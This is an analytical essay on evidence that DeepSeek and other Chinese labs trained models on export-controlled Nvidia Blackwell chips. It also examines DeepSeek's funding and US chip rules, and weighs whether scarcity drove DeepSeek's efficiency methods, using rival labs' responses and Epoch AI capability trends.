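In December 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* relayed a report that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. According to unnamed sources, companies had installed the chips in data centres in countries that allowed their sale, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* puts the number of chips at "several thousand" and reports that Nvidia was sceptical. In February 2026 a senior US official repeated the claim about Blackwell chips to Reuters and said they were probably in Inner Mongolia, but wouldn't say how the government knew.

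Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published the first technical evidence on 12 November 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He used only the labs' publicly released weights (trained parameters).

Before training starts, software fills a model's parameters with random-looking numbers. A generator produces them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, the software that most AI labs use, splits the work among parallel workers on the chip, and the number of workers depends on the chip's number of processor cores. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, repeats a simplified example of DePue's in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81.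 The same seed therefore puts the same numbers in different places on chips with different numbers of cores.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists core counts of 132 for Hopper chips, 148 for the Blackwell B series and 152 for the Blackwell GB series.

Training changes most of the starting values, but some stay the same. A model keeps a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and if a token never appears in the training text, its row can keep the values the generator produced. DePue found such rows and searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for one that reproduced them. He then tested the result on weights he had left out of the search.

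Some combinations in a search that large will match fairly well by luck. DePue calculated that the best lucky match should reach about 8 sigma (standard deviations) above random variation. The strongest matches for the six models he identified as Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

He also ran the software on real chips. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values from V3, according to the Russian news report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). Those values make up eight rows of 7,168 numbers, with each row representing one token. A Blackwell B300 couldn't reproduce them. For V4-Flash, the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows exactly and matched another 16 closely, while training had partly changed the remaining eight. The H100 reproduced none of them. Changing the seed by one broke the matches.

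DePue checked the method on 24 models whose developers had said publicly which hardware they used, and it gave the right answer every time. His results for Chinese labs were:

| Lab | Last model that matches Hopper | First main model that matches Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash and V4-Pro, April 2026 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
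| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 |
| Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun | The newest models he could read | None found |

This evidence suggests that DeepSeek trained V3 on the older chips, as it had said, so secret use of Blackwells doesn't explain the model's low cost. DeepSeek was the first of these labs to release a model trained on Blackwells, so by 2026 it may have been less constrained than most of its Chinese rivals.

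### What the fingerprint leaves open

The fingerprint identifies the chip that created the starting values. A lab could create them on one machine and train the model on others, so DePue writes only that the result "supports, without proving" the idea that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code has a small Blackwell part on top of weights from the Hopper period, so a single model can combine parts from both generations of chip.

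The fingerprint doesn't show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the export rules. The H800 has the same core count as the H100 and H200, which Nvidia couldn't legally sell to China, so the fingerprint also can't tell them apart. The claim that V3 ran on H800s still rests on DeepSeek's own statement.

DePue found one other chip that could leave the same trace. AMD's MI300X has 304 cores, and it reproduced the Blackwell layout when he ran it with only 148 or 152 of them switched on. He used small numerical differences to rule out the MI300X for V4-Flash, and he thinks it very unlikely for the other models. China can't freely import the MI300X either, so if DeepSeek had used it, the company would still have had access to restricted chips.

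His estimates of how many chips each lab used are much weaker. He divides a model's training computation by what one Blackwell chip can do in two to three months at 35% of its peak speed. This gives 2,000–2,500 chips for V4-Pro, with a range of 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000–2,500 for V3, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek reported, but this is a limited check because the method uses DeepSeek's own token count. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that the researchers aren't confident in these numbers. If they are roughly right, a V4-Pro cluster would cost $140–175 million at DePue's price of $70,000 a chip.

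There have been few independent checks so far. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he doesn't name them, and both companies compete with DeepSeek. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, cites an analysis published two days after the study, which found that DePue's public code came with data for only five sets of weights, not including V4-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The Vanguard USA found no comment from DeepSeek or the other companies. Since anyone can download the weights and rent an H100, a serious error in the V3 result would be fairly easy to expose.

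### Money, rented chips and Huawei in 2026

DeepSeek also became much richer in 2026. Liang said in 2024 that he had no plans to raise money in the short term. As late as April 2026, reports mentioned a raise of at least $300 million. The Decoder later reported that DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, DeepSeek plans to spend the money it raised on research and computing infrastructure.

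Two documents from Liang's meeting with the investors leaked in the summer. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which describes the minutes, says Liang told the investors that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates part of a recording, which Liang hasn't confirmed. In it he says that DeepSeek lacked the capital to buy as much high-quality labelled training data as American labs do. So by then money was also limiting DeepSeek, at least in buying data.

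A US rule that took effect on 19 November makes it harder for Chinese labs to use American chips abroad. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. By a rough calculation, 760 H800s or 300 Blackwell B200s would reach the threshold, so it is far below DePue's estimate for V4-Pro. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), companies already renting out more than this have 90 days to get a licence.

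The rule threatens DeepSeek's supply if it trained V4 on rented chips abroad, but changes little if it used smuggled chips in China. Whether renting was legal before the rule is now in dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that the export rules didn't cover computing provided as a service. But the agency that issued the guidance now says its October 2023 rule had already prohibited this for Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

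DeepSeek is also preparing to train on Chinese chips. *国芯训练国模！* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that DeepSeek plans to pretrain its next main model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, which it had mainly used for serving. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) adds the chip model and the year. Reports of the plan rely on unnamed industry sources, but the plan fits what Liang told investors. *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (The Standard, 2026) reports that he called training on Chinese chips one of the company's biggest strategic bets and expected the first deliveries between late 2026 and early 2027.

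Nobody has shown that this will work at V5's size. The nearest precedent came in June 2026, when a team that included Huawei said it had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). Pretraining a model of that size takes far more computation. Tenny Song of Deutsche Bank was impressed by DeepSeek's serving results on Ascend but thought large-scale pretraining would still need advanced foreign chips (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026).

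### What an H100 owner would also have wanted

For V3, DeepSeek had a moderate number of restricted chips and an uncertain future supply. To judge whether these limits led to its inventions, it helps to distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of fast links between them, which H100 owners hardly face. The table shows which of these shortages each method relieves.

| Method | What it relieves | Value to an H100 owner |
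|---|---|---|
| Limit of four chip groups per token | Slow network between groups | Small |
| Processors reserved for traffic | Chips waiting for data | Some, but less than on an H800 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Arithmetic and memory | About the same |
| Latent attention | Memory during writing | About the same |
| Adjustable biases for experts | Uneven load and the penalty's side effects | About the same |
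| GRPO | Memory for an extra model in reinforcement learning | About the same |

Slow links clearly caused the first two gains. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* describes DeepSeek's work on splitting up training as a way to make up for the H800's limited bandwidth. According to The Standard, DeepSeek suggested in its V3 report that chipmakers build separate hardware for communication, which would free the chips' processors for training. DeepSeek evidently regarded reserving processors for communication as a workaround.

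But working around the H800's slow links could at best bring DeepSeek level with a lab that had H100s, such as Meta, so it can't explain V3's elevenfold saving over Llama 3.1. The methods that the H800 most obviously forced on DeepSeek are therefore the weakest evidence of what richer labs had missed.

A chip shortage could still have encouraged the other methods. Suppose a method would save a million GPU-hours and take $5 million of research to find. A lab that can rent more chips at $2 an hour would save only $2 million, so it shouldn't do the research. A lab that can't get more chips at any price might pay the $5 million. This is perhaps the best version of the argument that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive, but on these numbers the gain wasn't cheap, and the richer labs were right not to look for it. A method counts as an unclaimed gain only if it was worth finding even for a lab that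 could buy chips freely.

Latent attention was probably worth using even without a chip shortage, because a lab with more users saves more memory by using it. Liang didn't mention chips when he described how DeepSeek found it. He said that a young researcher had been summarising how attention designs had evolved and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which took months to get it working. An AI researcher told the same interviewer that most companies would have rejected such an idea at the planning stage because they lacked confidence.

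Liang does link invention to scarcity elsewhere. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models from limited resources. In the leaked transcript, he says American labs haven't developed the skill of cutting costs "because they don't have to do it". He was pitching DeepSeek to investors at the time, and he has no more access to American labs' methods than other outsiders.

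In his 2024 interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese models needed twice as much computation as the best foreign ones because of weaker designs and training methods, and perhaps twice that because they used data less efficiently. He said DeepSeek was trying to close this fourfold gap. If he was right, DeepSeek worked on efficiency partly because foreign labs were ahead and kept their methods private.

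### Other labs under the same controls

The US controls applied to every Chinese lab, so if scarcity alone caused the gains, many of those labs should have been inventive. Liang's interviewer said that most Chinese companies had copied Llama's design for their products. Moonshot, which also trained on H800s, did scale up Muon. MiniMax and Zhipu had far less computing power than the American labs, but nobody credits them with as many new methods as DeepSeek. DePue found that the newest models he could read from five Chinese companies still matched Hopper chips, while DeepSeek had moved to Blackwell and kept finding savings in V4.

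DeepSeek differed from these companies in other ways. Liang thought Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the rival Chinese company 01.AI, attributed DeepSeek's low costs to the engineering habits of High-Flyer, according to The Standard. DeepSeek also had no outside investors until 2026 and didn't have to build many products. ChinaTalk reports, citing the leaked minutes, that management tries to limit assigned tasks to half of researchers' time and lets them spend the rest on their own ideas if computing power is available. That freedom seems to come more from a generous owner than from a shortage of chips.

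Economists have long argued about whether scarcity leads to invention. John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input becomes expensive, firms look for inventions that use less of it. His theory predicts the direction of research better than the amount. It would explain why DeepSeek worked hard to save computation, but not why it succeeded more than other labs. American labs also spend heavily on computation, so they had a reason to save it too.

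Evidence on the chip controls is mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But patent counts don't measure the quality of inventions, and chip companies gain a protected home market when foreign rivals can't sell there, whereas an AI lab just loses access to something it needs. The same paper credits hardware limits with forcing Chinese developers to become efficient, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also treats V3 and R1 as a response to the controls. Both papers use DeepSeek as an example of this theory but don't test it.

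Barnett found reasons to think that restricting chips may slow research on algorithms rather than speed it up, since researchers need computing power to test whether a method works. But he also estimated that labs could have developed about half of the innovations he listed with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Almost any lab could pursue ideas of that kind.

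### The comparison nobody can make

To measure the effect of the shortage, we would need to know what the same DeepSeek researchers would have done in 2023 and 2024 with all the H100s they wanted. They might have taken the easier route, as Thompson supposed, or run more experiments and found more gains.

No other lab is similar enough to show what DeepSeek would have done without the export controls. The controls hit all Chinese labs at once. American labs had better chips, but they also had different staff and goals, and they hide their methods. The size of DeepSeek's fleet is uncertain by tens of thousands of chips, so we can't say how severe its shortage was. People also chose DeepSeek as the example because it succeeded. A constrained lab that spent a year on a clever design and failed would probably not have published a paper about it.

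Comparing DeepSeek with itself over time doesn't help much either. Between V3 and V4 it gained access to better chips, but it also gained sixteen months of experience and could learn from what other labs published in that time. If V5 does train on Huawei chips, DeepSeek will again be working with more difficult hardware, but this time with $7.4 billion in new funding.

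## How other labs responded and how fast the methods spread

Nobody can test what DeepSeek would have done with more chips, but much of what its rivals did after January 2025 is public. If DeepSeek had shown them a large efficiency gain they had missed, they should have adopted its methods quickly, and the best models should then have improved faster than before.

### The first reactions

Nvidia's shares fell 16.86% on Monday, 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reports that Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell more than 10%. Nusca (2025) wrote that investors had come to terms with the broader implications of DeepSeek. Many of them seem to have reasoned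 that if a good model needs few chips, Nvidia will sell fewer.

Traders may have had other reasons to sell. One commentator, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of that week's reactions, suggested that traders expected harsher export rules or thought a strong free model would put some American labs out of business. Apple's shares rose 3.2% the same day. Industry sources consistently told Morgan Stanley that DeepSeek wasn't affecting plans to buy chips. The fall is evidence of what investors believed, and few of them knew what the closed labs already had.

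OpenAI's leaders responded within two days. Sam Altman called R1 impressive, particularly for its price, and said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases and that computing power mattered more than ever. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" that led OpenAI to o1, and that people had overreacted to the cost figures. Chen had an obvious interest in claiming that OpenAI already had these ideas, but the claim is easy to believe because OpenAI had released o1 four months earlier. He did not mention latent attention or 8-bit training.

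Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted that people would use far more AI as it became more efficient. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who noticed that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors on 29 January that Meta was still digesting some novel things DeepSeek had done and hoped to use some of them. Of all these statements, his is the closest to an admission that a rich lab had lacked something. It fits the evidence from Llama 3.1, the expensive dense model Meta had released the previous summer.

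### Releases and price cuts

Several labs released models soon after R1, but most of these can't have been responses to it, because a large model takes months to train.

| Date | Release | Planned before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | Google's updated Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes. It came out one day after R1. |
| 25 January 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max | The model, almost certainly. Alibaba may have hurried the release. |
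| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini | Yes. OpenAI had previewed it in December and promised it for about the end of January. |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Probably. Five weeks is very short for training and testing a new model. |
| 5 April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 | Largely. Zuckerberg said on 29 January that pretraining of a small version was finished. |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | Yes. OpenAI had announced it on 20 December. |
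| 2025 | Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, as an open model | No. Baidu had been committed to closed models. |

Baidu is the clearest case of a company changing its plans. Epoch AI says that Baidu cited DeepSeek as a motive for releasing ERNIE 4.5 openly, and that several other Chinese labs followed R1's example. Altman said on 31 January that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August it released two of them, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both companies changed how they distributed models, but that isn't evidence that they had learned to train them more cheaply.

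OpenAI priced o3-mini at $4.40 per million output tokens, 63% below o1-mini but still twice R1's price. It was also the first reasoning model OpenAI let people use for free in ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have influenced the price, though OpenAI had been cutting prices for similar models before anyone worried about DeepSeek.

Price cuts came much earlier in China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu all cut their prices sharply in May 2024, within weeks of V2's release. DeepSeek's direct competitors there had therefore noticed its low costs eight months before Wall Street did.

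### Who adopted the methods

The table gives an early use of each method by another lab, based on what developers published about their own models. A less well-known lab may have used a method sooner, so the delays are upper limits. The last row, on the sparse attention that DeepSeek introduced with V3.2, shows whether methods spread at a similar speed after R1 made the company famous.

| Method | DeepSeek published it | Early use elsewhere | Delay |
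|---|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | January 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE, March 2024 | 2 months |
| GRPO | February 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 months |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | Moonshot's Moonlight, February 2025 | 9 months |
| 8-bit training of a large model | December 2024 | Meta's Llama 4, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Sparse attention | September 2025 | Zhipu's GLM-5, February 2026 | 4–5 months |

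The labs that used similar methods soonest after DeepSeek probably didn't copy it, because they had too little time to test a method, train a model and prepare a release. Meta was already training Llama 4 when DeepSeek described its 8-bit method, so it had most likely worked out its own version. Alibaba released its small mixture-of-experts model only two months after DeepSeek's paper, and Databricks, an American software company, released a model with smaller experts in the same month. Several labs may have had the idea of splitting up the experts at about the same time.

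Latent attention is a better test, since DeepSeek clearly invented it. Moonshot's model, almost identical in design to a small version of V3, came nine months after V2. The French lab Mistral used latent attention in Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, 19 months after V2. These are long delays for a method that DeepSeek described in full and that anyone could download. Part of the reason may be that few people outside China paid attention to V2, whereas V3 and R1 gave other labs a proven design to copy whole.

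GRPO was also in use before R1 made it famous. Alibaba had trained a mathematics model with it by September 2024, the month OpenAI announced o1. But GRPO alone didn't give Alibaba a reasoning model to match o1, perhaps because it lacked a stronger pretrained model or didn't know that a very long run of reinforcement learning would pay off.

Some other labs chose not to use latent attention. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models both use versions of Google's grouped-query attention. Qwen3 also has no shared experts. These choices didn't obviously make the models worse. R1 scores 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. The large Qwen3 model, released three months after R1, scored 139.6, and gpt-oss-120b, released in August, scored 140.7.

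Epoch AI also estimates that training took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the July version of Qwen3 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 4.0 × 10²⁴ for the May version of R1. So two labs reached R1's original level without latent attention, using about a fifth more computation. We can't credit the difference to attention alone, since the models differ in many ways and some of the scores have wide margins of error. But if latent attention made training much more efficient, it would be odd for both labs to do so well without it.

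Meta's experience shows that adopting the methods doesn't guarantee a good model. Its Llama 4 Maverick used a mixture of experts with a shared expert and scored 133.0 on the ECI. DeepSeek's V3 had scored 133.1 three months earlier, and a March 2025 update had already raised that to 137.1.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google quickly adopted these methods in their closed models, already had them, or don't use them at all. The open-weight gpt-oss models are a partial exception, but OpenAI could have kept its best methods out of models that rivals would study.

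### Why spending rose

The investors who sold Nvidia were wrong about chip purchases. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results. They had spent $410 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which uses its own measure, projects $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch AI had forecast $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the companies spent $156.1 billion.

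OpenAI researchers had predicted something like this in January 2025. Noam Brown wrote that better algorithms improve the performance a lab gets from a given amount of computation, and that more computation improves it further, so the two work together. Amodei likewise expected labs to put their savings into smarter models.

Their argument explains why spending didn't fall, but it doesn't quite explain why it rose. In Amodei's invented example, spending ten times as much raises a model's score by 20 points, so doubling the budget from $50 million to $100 million adds about 6 points. A 2x compute multiplier raises the score at every budget, but doubling the budget still adds about 6 points. A lab would therefore have a reason to spend more only if extra points became more valuable as models improved, or if customers wanted to use the models much more.

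The second reason probably explains much of it. If the price of an answer falls tenfold and people ask for twenty times as many, total spending doubles. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing only three- to fourfold. It warns that direct comparisons are difficult, but a gap that wide would give cloud companies a strong reason to build more capacity, whatever a training run costs.

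Labs also trained larger models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, GPT-5 about three times as much at 6.6 × 10²⁵, and Grok 4 5 × 10²⁶, though it labels the GPT-5 and Grok 4 estimates speculative. DeepSeek made a similar increase from V3 to V4-Pro. Capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4, so OpenAI's training runs have grown roughly in line with the industry's spending. There is no evidence here that DeepSeek caused the increase, but the increase does rule out the simplest prediction of January 2025, that efficient training would leave the world with more chips than it needed.

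### No jump at the frontier

The ECI can help check whether the best models improved faster after R1. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models up to June 2026 includes no DeepSeek model. R1 came closest, scoring 139.7 when o1 held the record at 142.7.

The next table is calculated from the record-setting scores in Epoch AI's list.

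| Period | Records at start and end | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| February to December 2024 | Claude 3 Opus to o1 | 16.2 | 20 |
| December 2024 to April 2025 | o1 to o3 | 4.4 | 13 |
| April to December 2025 | o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro | 8.0 | 12 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 7.4 | 15 |

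The frontier moved faster in the ten months before R1 than in any period after it. The comparison depends on the starting point, because GPT-4 was so far ahead in 2023 that the record hardly moved for a year. The frontier rose an average of 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, and 13 points a year from o1 to Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek can't be credited with most of that increase in pace, because it came from OpenAI's reasoning models, which preceded R1.

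Two Epoch AI analyses date the faster pace to before R1. One fits separate lines to ordinary and reasoning models, and finds gains of 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. An earlier analysis looked for when the pace changed and found April 2024, with the best score rising about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. April 2024 is a little early for reasoning models, so Epoch AI says only that the timing roughly coincides with them.

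Meta's Llama 3.1 models give a rough idea of how large a gain this check would reveal, because Meta trained all three sizes on about the same amount of text. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the ECI by 10.1 points, and going from 70 to 405 billion raised it by 3.5, which implies 5 to 11 points for ten times the computation. One commentator Mowshowitz quotes thought DeepSeek had given OpenAI more than a tenfold increase in effective computing power. If so, the next record-setting models should have been 5 to 11 points above the trend. The four records after R1, through GPT-5, were all within 1.5 points of it.

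A twofold gain would add only 1.4 to 3.2 points by the same calculation. Epoch AI's range for the next record-setting model extends about 3 points either side of the trend line, so a gain of that size could easily have gone unnoticed. The trend could also already include it, since Epoch AI fitted the line mostly to models released after R1. The ECI is therefore good evidence against a sudden tenfold gain, but almost none against a twofold one.

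The jump in the index came from OpenAI's o1, which in December 2024 scored 8.4 points above the line for ordinary models, more than a year of progress at the old rate. That makes o1 a better candidate than V3 for the break in the trend that Yudkowsky expected. R1 came within 3 points of o1 five weeks after o1's full release. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), o1 held the record for a little over three months, the second-longest lead after GPT-4's, which lasted about a year. The Decoder reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically keeps it for about seven weeks.

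### How far behind DeepSeek and other Chinese labs are

The same scores show how long DeepSeek took to match the frontier. For each DeepSeek model, the table lists the first record-setting model that scored at least as high.

| DeepSeek model | Score | First record at or above that score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 |
| V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3.5 |
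| R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 |
| V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 |
| V4-Pro update, August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6 |

The scores are uncertain by a few points, which could shift any of these gaps by a few months. Still, R1 came at an unusually good time for DeepSeek, because reasoning models were so new. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, ran its own evaluation of V4-Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, close to the figure in the table.

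DeepSeek's lag behind US labs is typical of Chinese labs. Epoch AI finds that every record-setting model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. It also finds that the best open models lagged closed ones by three months on average up to October 2025 and by four since January 2026.

The two averages differ partly because of method. For open models, Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and counts a model as having caught up if it beats the older record-setter in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring a higher central score instead would lengthen the lag from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI adds that the real gap may be wider, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs don't always release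 their best models.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the US and China has almost closed, and The Next Web (2026) gives that report's figure as 2.7%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. But a percentage of a benchmark score or rating is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's 8-point gap is only about 5% of GPT-5.5's score, yet closing it takes more than half a year. Even on this measure, The Next Web reports, the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%.

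Others think Chinese labs are falling further behind. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between the US and China may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, says a lag of three to six months could grow to nine. It attributes this to tighter US rules on renting chips abroad, which have reportedly forced Zhipu to delay releases, and to American labs' better defences against distillation. In the ranking it cites, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. However, the index had recently changed its tests, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year. He thinks many Americans still fear losing the race because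 they haven't got over the shock of DeepSeek.

Computing power alone could explain a gap of this size. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also differ by a factor of about 16. On the Llama scale, 16 times the computation corresponds to 5 to 13 points, or roughly 5 to 11 months of progress at the frontier. The measured gap of about seven months falls within that range. This calculation is crude because it relies on one family of models from 2024 and a speculative estimate for GPT-5. But if it is roughly right, American and Chinese labs get similar results from the same amount of computation, which would be surprising if either side had been keeping a large gain to itself.
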